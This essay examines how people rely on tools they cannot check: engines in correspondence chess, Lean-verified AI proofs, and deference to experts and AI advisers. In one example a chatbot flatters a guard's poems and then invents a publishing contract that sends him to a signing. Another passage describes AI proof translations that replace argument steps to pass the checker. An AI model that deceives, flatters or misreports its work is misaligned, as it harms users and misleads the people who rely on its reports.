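| 34th | No wins for anyone by August 2026 |

The 33rd championship final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, according to Tani's (2025) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. All ten wins were against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event. The ten players who were still playing him when he died each got a full point and shared the title. The other six had already drawn with him and also drew all their other games, so they finished half a point behind. Under the federation's 2026 rules, adjudicators would normally settle such unfinished games.

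In his report for the following year, Tani (2026) says that 54% of the games in the 34th final (about 57 of 105) had finished by 23 August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws!" The share of draws could fall slightly as the remaining games finish, because players may agree a quick draw in a dull position but play on for months in one they hope to win. Draws are about as common at lower levels, where Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts their share at around 98% in many tournaments.

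### Why the draws don't measure the player

What these players do differently from one another almost never changes a result, which is close to saying that they contribute nothing. The two latest finals produced about 183 draws in a row, leaving aside Dronov's forfeits. If each game had even a 2% chance of producing a winner, a run that long would happen only about one time in forty.

But every player in these events has an engine, so the results compare human-engine teams with each other. If an engine playing alone would lose five games in 100 against this field, and every player were careful enough to prevent those losses, every game would be a draw, just as if every player had copied the engine's first choice without checking it.

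Chess itself may also limit how much a player can gain by improving on the engine. *The future of chess* (2023), a note on that year's correspondence chess congress, lists as unsolved whether perfect play leads to a draw or a win for one side. If it leads to a draw, even a player who improved on the engine and made only perfect moves would draw against an opponent who made no losing mistake.

Measuring the player's contribution requires a match between engines playing alone and human–engine teams, with the same engines, hardware and thinking time. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), which maps 84 groups of recent chess studies, makes the general point that evidence that people play better with an engine doesn't establish that the pair is better than the engine. Nearly all amateurs would play better with an engine's help, and better still if the engine chose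 every move.

If the team won 2% of the games in such a match, lost 1% and drew the rest, its lead would stand out from chance only after about 1,200 games. Starting from unbalanced openings, with each side playing both colours, would make any difference between the sides easier to detect. Organisers have begun to use such openings to produce wins. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum thread that Jouni (2025) started, a participant in one such event looks forward to a tournament where 99% of the games won't be draws.

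Simulations provide some indirect evidence. Shoresh and Loewenstein paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. Neither program searched ahead. When they disagreed about a move, a third program, the "manager", picked one of the two suggestions. With partners of nearly equal strength, Maia alone scored 40% against a fixed opponent and Leela 35%, while the pair scored 54% with the best manager. With a very strong engine as manager, the pair scored only 50%, though that engine would have scored 94% playing its own moves.

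Managers choosing between moves suggested by the chess engines Leela and Maia produced a small gain when Leela was somewhat stronger, but none when it was much stronger. An "oracle" manager, which could play out each suggestion against the actual opponent before choosing, still found improvements in the most unequal teams. The weaker partner's suggestion was therefore better in a few positions that mattered a great deal, but no realistic manager could identify them.

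The simulations involved no people. They used a program that imitates a strong amateur's instant choice of move, which is a poor stand-in for a grandmaster with two weeks and several engines. They make it plausible that a much weaker partner can sometimes add something but can't tell when, though they don't show how often this happens in correspondence chess.

### What the player still decides

A correspondence player still makes many choices that affect the game. He picks the opening, and can choose it to suit a particular opponent, as Edwards did. He decides how much risk to take, which engines to run and for how long, and how to divide his days between a dozen or more games. He also decides when to offer a draw, although if his opponent declines, he normally can't offer again for ten moves. Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba, two of the ten joint champions, drew with each other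 in 15 moves, according to a score posted in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Jouni, 2023).

The player also chooses the moves, often freely. Uri Blass, writing in the same thread, expected players to find ways to draw with moves the engine didn't suggest but didn't rate as mistakes. He assumed everyone checked their moves with an engine first, and said he wouldn't be surprised if the only win in the event came from someone copying a move wrongly.

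A player rarely gains by overriding the engine, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the engine's first choice worsens the result of the game once in 5,000 moves and the player catches half of those mistakes. He then improves on the engine once in 10,000 moves. If he replaces a sound move with a losing one more often than that, including by entering the wrong move by accident, he does worse than if he had always followed the engine. He can avoid this by overriding the engine only when a second engine rates the alternative as equally good, but then he leaves the important judgement to the second engine.

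The player chooses the moves but has almost no control over the result, except by blundering. This leaves open whether a person who knowingly follows a better judge is still deciding, but the player has good reasons to follow the engine and is not doing so because of tiredness or a deadline.

Organisers have looked for other ways to separate the players. One tie-break in the rulebook gives points for predicting the opponent's next move. A player who always follows his engine is easy to predict, so he can benefit from choosing the less obvious of two equal moves. Nickel's test event, which began in November 2025, splits the points from a draw 3–1 if one side finishes with more material. Both changes give the player's choices some effect on the standings again, though they don't make him better at chess than his engine.

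Edwards thinks correspondence chess is an early warning for accountants, doctors and lawyers. The comparison is fair in one respect, because those professions will also have difficulty checking tools that are better than they are at much of the work. But chess is unusually favourable to the tool, because the rules fix the goal and the board gives the engine all the information that determines the result. The office manager could improve on her tax tool's choice about the van only because she knew of a contract that the tool had no record of. She would lose that advantage if the firm gave the tool access to its contracts.

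## Mathematical proofs found by AI

A chess engine gives its user a move and an estimate of how good that move is. An AI system that proves a theorem also gives its user the argument for it, which is either valid or not. So a mathematician can, in principle, check a result she could never have found, instead of trusting the system.

### A problem open for decades

Suppose a phone company wants to connect a thousand towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists had long wanted a method that always finds one in linear time without making random choices. Linear time means that the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the best such method exceeded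 linear time by a factor that grows extremely slowly. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem.

On 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solved the problem of finding a minimum spanning tree in deterministic linear time, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra model) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their work as verifying the AI's treatment, then simplifying and clarifying it.

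The answer for one network was already easy to check. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe a linear-time test of whether a given tree is the cheapest, so the phone company could confirm its result without understanding the new algorithm. But the paper's claim covers every possible network, so no number of test runs can establish it. That requires a proof, which somebody has to check.

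By their own account, Khanna and colleagues judged the AI's argument on its merits rather than simply approving it. They therefore decided whether to present it as a theorem, although almost none of the ideas were theirs. However, few people can judge a hard proof this way, and AI systems now produce proofs much faster than specialists can read them. OpenAI alone released 722 mathematics papers in the autumn of 2026.

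### What the kernel checks

Computers can do this kind of checking if someone writes the proof in a suitable language. The most popular is Lean, which dates from 2013. Mathematicians may skip a page of algebra in an ordinary paper, but a Lean proof has to include every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one would write the numbers as 2*j* and 2*k*, use the rule that 2*j* + 2*k* = 2(*j* + *k*), and conclude that the sum is twice a whole number. Each step must follow from a basic rule, a definition or a theorem that has already been proved.

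A small program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the whole proof if any fails. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026), who designed the language, stresses that anyone can export a proof and check it independently. As long as the kernel works, it doesn't matter how unreliable the AI system that found the proof is.

One example is OpenAI's November result on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The standard method takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that OpenAI's theorem settles how far this can be improved in the usual theoretical model. That model counts gates, each of which multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. The minimum is about *N* times the square root of log *N* gates. Ignoring constant factors, a million samples would take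 roughly 20 million operations by the standard method and 4.5 million by the best possible one.

A person who wants to rely on the theorem can read a Lean file much shorter than the 41-page paper, which defines a gate, the cost and the transform, and states the theorem. Within a day of the release, a blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt the Lean proof on an Apple computer in about four hours. The rebuilt proof had no unfinished steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Ikesan also tried a version of the statement with the wrong exponent, 1/3, and the check rejected it. By 1 December no specialist had published a review of the mathematics.

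A Lean proof is close to what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, because a computer can check it in a few hours. In their model, the boss looks into the options herself less often as her adviser improves. But a person with Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can check every proof however good the AI becomes, and the kernel will reject an invalid one even if she has never studied the subject.

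Kernels can have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that the language has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through. Lean's developers nonetheless advertise on its website that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". Checking a proof with a second kernel written by someone else makes it much less likely that a false proof will be accepted by accident. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes doing this for OpenAI's matrix multiplication result, with one kernel written in C++ and another in Rust.

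Some checks also need more computing power than most people have. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, which would take about 150 days to read at one line a second without stopping. The Xena post describes how its author ran out of memory trying to check the proof, and succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic provided.

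### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a short Lean version that looks right but covers all the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. An AI system asked to disprove it could do so at once, and the kernel would accept the disproof. A headline announcing that AI had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem with a computer-checked proof would still be wrong, because the proof would refute only the faulty Lean version.

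The opposite mistake is to write conditions that nothing can meet. Any claim is true of networks in which every link costs both more and less than a dollar, because no such networks exist. A faulty definition can have the same effect and be much harder to notice. Go Check Yourself guarded against this by constructing an example of the objects that one of OpenAI's theorems is about.

Kernels can't catch either mistake. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows that "a conclusion follows from the assumptions", not that the statement means what its reader thinks. For this reason, they want mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes all the proofs.

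Reading the statement can take anywhere from a minute to several weeks. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine the meaning of this version of the theorem. Checking them at a minute a line would take more than two working weeks, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

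The post suggests that the best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is less circular than it sounds because if one group were defined incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But this reasoning depends on the theorem claiming that the list is complete, and other mistakes in a definition can make a theorem easier to prove.

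A reader can also be wrong about which theorem the code covers. For about 38 of some 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but someone who hears that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

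Lean catches close to 100% of invalid proof steps, but catching a wrong statement depends on the people who read it. Researchers could measure how often readers catch these errors by planting wrong definitions in Lean files and counting how many mathematicians notice.

### Checking without understanding

Mathematicians who read a proof usually learn whether it is correct and why it works at the same time. Checking a proof in a proof language such as Lean can establish that it is correct without explaining why it works. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had "some small lingering doubts" about a difficult proof of his own. Slides from the project behind Lean (2026) describe how a team led by Johan Commelin checked the proof in Lean and made only minor corrections. The team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

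Philosophers argued about this separation long before AI could prove much. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting their theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole proof and see that it works. Nobody could do that with Appel and Haken's proof, so mathematicians had to rely partly on evidence that the computer was reliable, much as physicists do with their instruments.

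Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations, and on their confidence in whoever did them.

Both replies still hold up where checking proofs is concerned. Wang (2026), in *Programs and Proofs*, notes that the four-colour theorem has had a verified proof in Rocq, another proof language, since 2005. Anyone who accepts that proof still relies on evidence about a computer, as Tymoczko said, but the computer's part is now a small, general-purpose kernel that many people have examined. Mathematicians did not have complete certainty without computers either. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result she uses.

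The replies don't help with understanding, which has become the harder problem. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) describes many AI proofs as too big for humans to digest. When OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz had worked towards for much of her career. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. When she asked Astra what one central construction was for, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper.

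The conjecture has a Lean certificate, so Moshkovitz can accept it without following the argument. To understand why it is true, she relies partly on an AI system's explanations, which no kernel checks. These explanations are soft information in Aghion and Tirole's sense, even though the theorem is hard information.

A paper may not even explain the proof that the computer checked. OpenAI also proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of this result doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI system translating an argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the code, so it may repair or replace a step. The theorem still holds, because the Lean proof is itself a proof, but a student of the written version may be learning an argument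 that nobody has checked.

Mathematicians differ on how much this matters. Aaronson says the Lean certificates for another pair of AI proofs establish correctness to a level "considerably beyond" what journals normally demand, and he has no patience left for people who deny the results. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but "deeply concerned" by calls to put all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible, because they think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

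Understanding a proof now matters little for accepting the theorem as true, but it matters more for the remaining work of judging thousands of lines of definitions. That work takes a feel for the subject that mathematicians have traditionally acquired by working through proofs. If they stop working through proofs, Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use will apply to them as well.

### What mathematicians still decide

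A mathematician with a kernel doesn't decide whether a theorem is true, but then nobody ever did. She has three other decisions to make.

- Which problem to work on. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed a question about quantum computers in 2007, and OpenAI's model answered it in 2026, the opposite way from what most experts expected. They had no influence on the answer but a good deal on the fact that anyone looked for it.
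- Which statement to prove. This includes the definitions, and whether they capture the original question. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns all possible texts, and the person who asked a question can often clear up an ambiguity by saying what she meant.
- Whether to rely on the result. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of its results without Lean proofs "could have issues", and three of those papers have since been retracted over a sign error. A valid theorem may also be the wrong one for a given use. Maier expects MRI scanners and audio software to keep using the old Fourier method, because the model charges nothing for moving data, which dominates the running time of real programs.

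She can lose the second decision without noticing. If an AI system drafts the formal statement and its definitions as well as the proof, and she approves them because the kernel reported no errors, she is in the same position as the office manager with her tax return. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but she still has to judge whether that statement and its definitions express the theorem she intended.

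### Where nobody can write the statement

The same method works outside mathematics if someone can say exactly what success means. De Moura describes a general-purpose AI that rewrote a file-compression library in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits the method because it has an obvious requirement, that unpacking a compressed file returns the original. A developer could likewise specify that her shop's checkout page must never show an old price, but she would struggle to specify everything else she wants from the page.

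Suppose the tax tool came with a proof that deducting the whole cost of the van now is at least as good as spreading the deduction over five years, provided the firm's tax rate stays at 15%. The proof would be valid, but its statement would omit the contract that only the office manager knows about, and that contract makes the 15% assumption false.

In war, the difficulty often lies entirely in whether the assumptions are true. Software could have proved that the strike on the school in Minab followed from the targeting rules and the database, because the database listed the site as military. Finding the error meant looking at satellite images, which no proof would have required.

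Some medical questions have exact answers, such as whether a dose exceeds a published limit for the patient's weight. Whether the drug is worth its side effects depends on uncertain evidence and on what the patient cares about. In public policy, people disagree about the goal itself. An agency could prove that its algorithm treats identical files identically, but citizens would still dispute which facts belong in the file. A person using an AI tool for these decisions can ask for reasons, data and a record of past accuracy, all of which can be useful, but she can't have a proof checker verify the answer.

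## Following an expert whose advice cannot be checked

A mathematician with a proof checker can reject an invalid proof in a field she has never studied. People who consult human experts have no comparable way to check the advice they get, and philosophers have long argued about what taking advice on trust involves.

Suppose a surgeon recommends removing a growth from a patient's thyroid gland, and a technical adviser tells the minister responsible for an old dam that it would not survive a large flood. The patient and the minister can both refuse the advice, but neither can assess the reasoning behind it. If they accept it, they are deferring, which means adopting someone's judgement because of its source, without assessing the reasons for it. Deferring may be rational, but it may still be unclear whether they have decided anything.

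### Refusing to think for oneself

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needs its carburettor rebuilt. He argues that such beliefs can be rational because a person can have good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons for them. For example, a patient with no evidence about her own thyroid may have reason to think that her surgeon carried out the inquiry the question requires. If this were not good enough, Hardwig argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

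Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A patient can object to a surgeon's advice, but only someone with the surgeon's training can tell whether her objections are any good. She may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to her. In Hardwig's view, she should not diagnose herself after reading a little about her condition.

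Experts also defer to other experts whose work they cannot check. Hardwig describes a particle physics article whose 99 authors measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors could not have said how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article.

As an exception, Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is protecting colleagues. Such accusations matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments directly. The minister can't judge the flood calculations, but he can find out that his adviser used to work for the firm that would repair the dam.

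### Ninety-five against seventy

A numerical example shows how far Hardwig's argument goes. Suppose the minister answers yes/no questions about dams correctly 70% of the time and his adviser does so 95% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the adviser is equally likely to be wrong whether the minister is right or wrong.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
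|---|---|---|
| Minister right | 0.665 | 0.035 |
| Minister wrong | 0.285 | 0.015 |

Only the adviser is right on 28.5% of questions, and only the minister is right on 3.5%. They therefore disagree on 32% of questions, and the adviser is right in about 89% of those disagreements. A minister who always follows the adviser is right 95% of the time. If he followed his own view in one disagreement out of ten, chosen on a hunch unrelated to who was right, his accuracy would fall to 92.5%.

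Philosophers call this the track-record argument. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) credits it to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. Zagzebski concludes that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the question, instead of being weighed alongside them. This is called the pre-emption view.

The table supports her view of what the minister should do, but not of how sure he should be. When he and the adviser agree, they are right 98% of the time (0.665/0.680). When they disagree, the adviser is right 89% of the time, so the chance of error is about five times as high. He might order the demolition of the dam at 98% but ask for another study at 89%. If he discards his own opinion, he can't tell which case he is in.

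The 70% is also an average. The minister may have watched a crew reinforce the dam when he was a young engineer, and that work may never have entered the adviser's records. If he is right 99% of the time on questions like this one, the probability that he is right when they disagree is about 84% (odds of 0.0495 to 0.0095). The office manager was in the same position when her tax tool chose how to deduct the van.

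Jennifer Lackey makes a more basic objection to pre-emption. If an authority's view replaces all of a person's own reasons, they have no reasons left that could show them the authority has said something monstrous. Lange summarises Lackey's related point that people raised in a corrupt community would have no way to question the authorities it taught them to trust. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose word is weighed with other evidence, and she later applied her criticism to experts who prey on those who trust them.

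Raz had already allowed for some exceptions in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Someone who can't reliably add thirty numbers can still see that a total is wrong if exactly one of the numbers has a fraction and the total is whole. So a person might follow an authority except when it makes a clear mistake. This exception covers the monstrous cases Lackey has in mind, provided the person can still recognize what is monstrous, but it doesn't cover mistakes that only an expert would notice.

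A minister who stops forming opinions also loses an easy way to notice a drop in his adviser's accuracy. If it fell from 95% to 75%, perhaps because the adviser had moved to a type of dam he knew less well, the two would disagree on 40% of questions instead of 32%. After about 300 questions, that rise would be hard to attribute to chance, and the minister could notice it without knowing any of the correct answers. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model has no such signal and learns of a change in her adviser mainly by investigating proposals. The signal works only if the minister commits to an answer before he hears the adviser's. Raz's theory allows him to write down his opinion and then follow the adviser anyway, because it holds that authority excludes acting on one's own judgement, not forming one.

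### Where the 95% comes from

The calculation assumes that the minister knows how good his adviser is. Hardwig thought that a layperson who asked the right questions could expose only the more obvious quacks, and that when the best experts disagree, the layperson must suspend belief or pick a side on some non-rational basis. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is less pessimistic. He argues that a novice who lacks the experts' reasons may still have reasons to think that one expert's are better, and he lists five possible sources of them. The table adds how each source applies when the adviser is an AI tool.

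| Evidence | Human expert | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments against rivals | Whether she answers objections that her rival can't | It can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection, sound or not |
| Agreement of other experts | How many agree, and whether they reached their views separately | Several tools may share training data or an underlying model |
| Appraisals by people who know the field | Degrees, licences, colleagues' ratings | Test scores and certificates, often from the developer |
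| Interests and biases | Fees, employers, friendships | The developer's business, and training that rewards pleasing the user |
| Track record | Past results | Results on thousands of test cases, for one version of the tool |

Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, which a novice can't check, and exoteric ones, which he can. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse is esoteric when she makes it but becomes exoteric on the day, when anyone can see whether the eclipse happens. Since most of an expert's premises are esoteric, the novice usually has to judge a debate between experts by indirect signs, such as one side rebutting every point while the other never does. Goldman concedes that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of expertise, because a well-coached witness can give them too. They are even weaker evidence in a language model, which is fluent about nearly everything.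 *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a chatbot that displays its reasoning step by step encourages users to see it as their intellectual superior and defer to it.

Agreement from a second expert adds evidence only to the extent that the second expert's judgment is independent of the first's. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence. Suppose the minister gets a second opinion from another adviser who is also right 95% of the time, and both advisers disagree with him. If the advisers' errors are independent, they are right with probability 99.4%. If the second always repeats the first, the probability stays at 89%. If they are wrong together on 4% of questions, perhaps because both rely on the same flood records, it is 91%. A patient who asks two chatbots built on the same model may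 be getting something close to one opinion.

If the minister and his adviser are wrong together on 4% of questions instead of 1.5%, they are right only 94.5% of the time when they agree, so their agreement gives him no reassurance. He would still be sensible to defer when they disagree, since the adviser would be right in 96% of those cases.

A track record looks like the best of the five, and an AI tool's can be very long, but it covers only questions that somebody managed to answer. Suppose the adviser's 95% comes from dams that engineers later drained and inspected, and that he is right only 65% of the time about the others, which nobody inspects because their faults are harder to see. If he and the minister disagree about an uninspected dam, the minister is more likely to be right (0.245 to 0.195), as long as his own 70% holds for those dams. The minister has no better evidence that his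 70% holds for them than that the adviser's 95% does.

The people who score the adviser's answers can also make the same mistakes he does. If his record measures how often other engineers agreed with him, an error that the whole profession makes counts as a success. With 15 such errors in every 100 questions, a recorded accuracy of 95% would be a true accuracy of 80%, and the adviser would be right in 63% of disagreements, not 89%. Many medical AI tools have this kind of record because their developers scored them against doctors' diagnoses.

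A novice seems to need some expertise to use Goldman's list, since he has to know which credentials mean anything and which test cases resemble his own. He can still do better than choosing at random, and he can rely on institutions that help him judge experts, such as a licensing board or a hospital that publishes its surgeons' results. He then defers to the institution as well, and Hardwig points out that consulting more experts about which experts to trust extends a person's dependence without ending it.

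### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Since 2024 philosophers have debated whether any of this applies to machines. Goldman defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions, which excludes a system that has no beliefs. Rico Hauswald defines an authority by its function, as a source in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, so an AI system can qualify. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on how to model AI as a source of testimony, places Hauswald among those who revise the traditional concepts to fit AI.

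Critics say the revision removes something essential. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that anything that can't be held accountable can't be an epistemic authority. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines can't be responsible for what they do, which limits when their outputs can serve as reasons for belief. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, hold that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. But they say a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer another critic of the comparison by suggesting that AI may be a new kind of case, partly an instrument and partly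 an expert.

The patient can make much of her decision without settling this. The 95/70 calculation uses only reliability and would apply equally to a thermometer. Accountability has practical value to the patient because she can sue a surgeon, and because a surgeon who might lose her licence has a motive to admit that a case is beyond her. Understanding matters because an adviser who understands a field is more likely to notice when a question falls outside it. Ferrario and colleagues' hybrid is attractive for the same reasons, but it requires the doctor to have mastered the tool. In clinical studies, teams of doctors and AI have often done no better than the AI alone.

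Lange thinks that the usual objections to pre-emption apply more strongly to AI. Users may assume that such an accurate system has already considered whatever they know, and it gives few of the signs, such as hesitation or incoherence, by which people notice that a human expert has gone wrong. He proposes that users defer by default and stop, or think again, in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which somebody has validated the system
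- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as an alternative to pre-emption in which the AI's output is one reason among others. In practice it is closer to pre-emption with four exceptions, since a user defers when none of them applies. The exceptions are sensible, but a patient could apply only the last two herself. She would need information from the hospital to discover bias, or to learn that a scanner's software has never been tried on people of her age. Lange accepts that few current systems meet his requirements, and thinks narrow medical imaging tools come closest.

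An AI system can also influence the evidence people use to judge it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out that language models increasingly select the information people receive, often in place of a search engine. A patient who asks a chatbot whether chatbots are reliable about thyroid growths gets all five of Goldman's kinds of evidence from the source she is trying to assess.

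### Whose choice it is

Whether a person who defers to an expert still decides is a separate question, and Raz offers the best-known reason to think so. His normal justification thesis says that one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by following the first person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The minister already has reasons to protect the villages below the dam and to keep the farms supplied with water. If he serves those ends better by following the adviser, then he acts on his own reasons when he defers, and he has used his own judgement in choosing whom to follow. Raz was writing about commands, mainly those of governments, but the argument fits advice at least as well.

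The opposing view is that a choice one can't evaluate isn't one's own. Robert Paul Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), held that an autonomous person may do what someone else tells him to do, but never because he was told. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes a version of this argument about AI. Ji uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, which means confronting a large and often irreversible choice as one's own, and drifting into a future through inertia or circumstance. An AI system can make drifting look like opting by presenting ranked options and waiting for the user to click.

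Ji's opening example is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised them for months, then told him that it had negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and that he should go to a particular place in his town to sign it. He prepared carefully and went, but the chatbot had made everything up. Nobody forced him, and he took each step for a reason that seemed good to him.

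Wolff's standard is too strict to be useful. By that standard, Hardwig's physicists did not decide to publish their own results, and nobody who takes an antibiotic has decided to. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* argues that thinking autonomously doesn't require independence from other people. Still, something is lost when a person never works anything out. *Why Think for Yourself?* (Matheson, 2022) describes a tension between thinking for oneself, which is part of any healthy intellectual life, and taking the best route to the truth, which usually means asking someone else. In later work, Raz added that authority is justified only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself, which most people would say is not the case when choosing a husband or wife.

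Part of the disagreement goes away if we specify what the person decides. The minister can decide who assesses the dam's safety and what to do about the answer, but he doesn't decide whether the dam is safe, because that is a physical fact.

### Facts and aims

The surgeon's recommendation depends on how bad each outcome would be for the patient, as well as on the medical facts. Suppose the operation would cut the chance that the growth spreads from 4% to 1%, but has a 2% chance of permanently damaging the patient's voice. The operation is then worth having if voice damage would be less than one and a half times as bad for her as the growth spreading. The surgeon is the authority on the three probabilities, but the patient knows how much she depends on her voice, for example whether she sings for a living. If the surgeon says only "you should have it out", the surgeon has relied on her own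 comparison of the two harms or a typical patient's, and a patient who follows the advice defers on that comparison too, probably without realising it.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever acceptable to defer to others on values. Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) begins with the observation that it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because somebody said so, but not odd to believe a stranger about a train time. Alison Hills argued the same year that moral life requires understanding why an action is right, which a person doesn't gain by accepting an answer. David Enoch defended deference in 2014 with the example of someone who tends to support his country's wars and later regret it, and who has a friend with a better record of judging them. If he follows his own opinion for the sake of thinking independently, he puts other people's lives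 at greater risk.

Enoch's argument is strong when a mistake would harm someone else, as the minister's would. A minister with poor judgement about acceptable risk would do better to listen to someone wiser than to protect his independence. Hills's concern remains, though, because the minister has to explain the decision to the people living below the dam, and "my adviser said so" doesn't explain why their risk was acceptable. How much risk to accept is also a political question, and voters didn't elect the adviser to decide it.

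Whether the patient would rather risk her voice or her health depends on what she cares about. It isn't a moral question on which someone else might be more reliable. A friend who knows her well can sometimes predict her preference better than she can, and an AI system with a long history of her conversations might too. But even a good prediction doesn't make the choice for her, because she could change her mind tomorrow without being mistaken, and the prediction would then be wrong.

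### When deferring is still deciding

A person who can't check an expert's answer can still influence the outcome by having reasons for choosing that expert, by setting the aims, and by being able to withdraw and go elsewhere. Each of these can fail while the others hold.

A person's reasons for choosing an expert matter only if she would have chosen differently had the evidence been different. A patient who takes whichever surgeon the clinic assigns may do well, but the clinic made that choice. She has a little more say if she went to that clinic because it publishes its results. The security guard trusted the chatbot because it admired his poems, and it would probably have admired any poems.

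The patient could find out whether she set the aims by asking what the surgeon would recommend to someone who didn't sing. If the advice is the same, either her aims had no influence on it or the case is so clear that they made no difference, and the surgeon should be able to tell her which. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, similarly wants AI agents to state, for each consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed it. He describes having AI agents build a whole mobile app when he knew what the app was for but not how to read its code. He tested whether each task he had specified could be done, and sent back corrections with reasons, such as that a screen people would glance at for one second needed larger text. He could read and dispute the agents' reasons for their technical choices, but he couldn't verify them. This is one practitioner's account of his own project,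 but it shows that a person who couldn't check the work still determined a good deal of what he got.

A right to withdraw gives a person little control if nothing would prompt her to use it or if using it would do too much harm. The minister can formally dismiss his adviser, but if only the adviser's firm can run the flood model, he would lose the model too. A person also needs a signal to withdraw, such as a bad outcome, a second opinion or a rising rate of disagreement. If a decision can't be reversed, the right ends when the decision is carried out. The patient can change surgeons until she is given the anaesthetic, so what she does before then matters more than any right she formally keeps.

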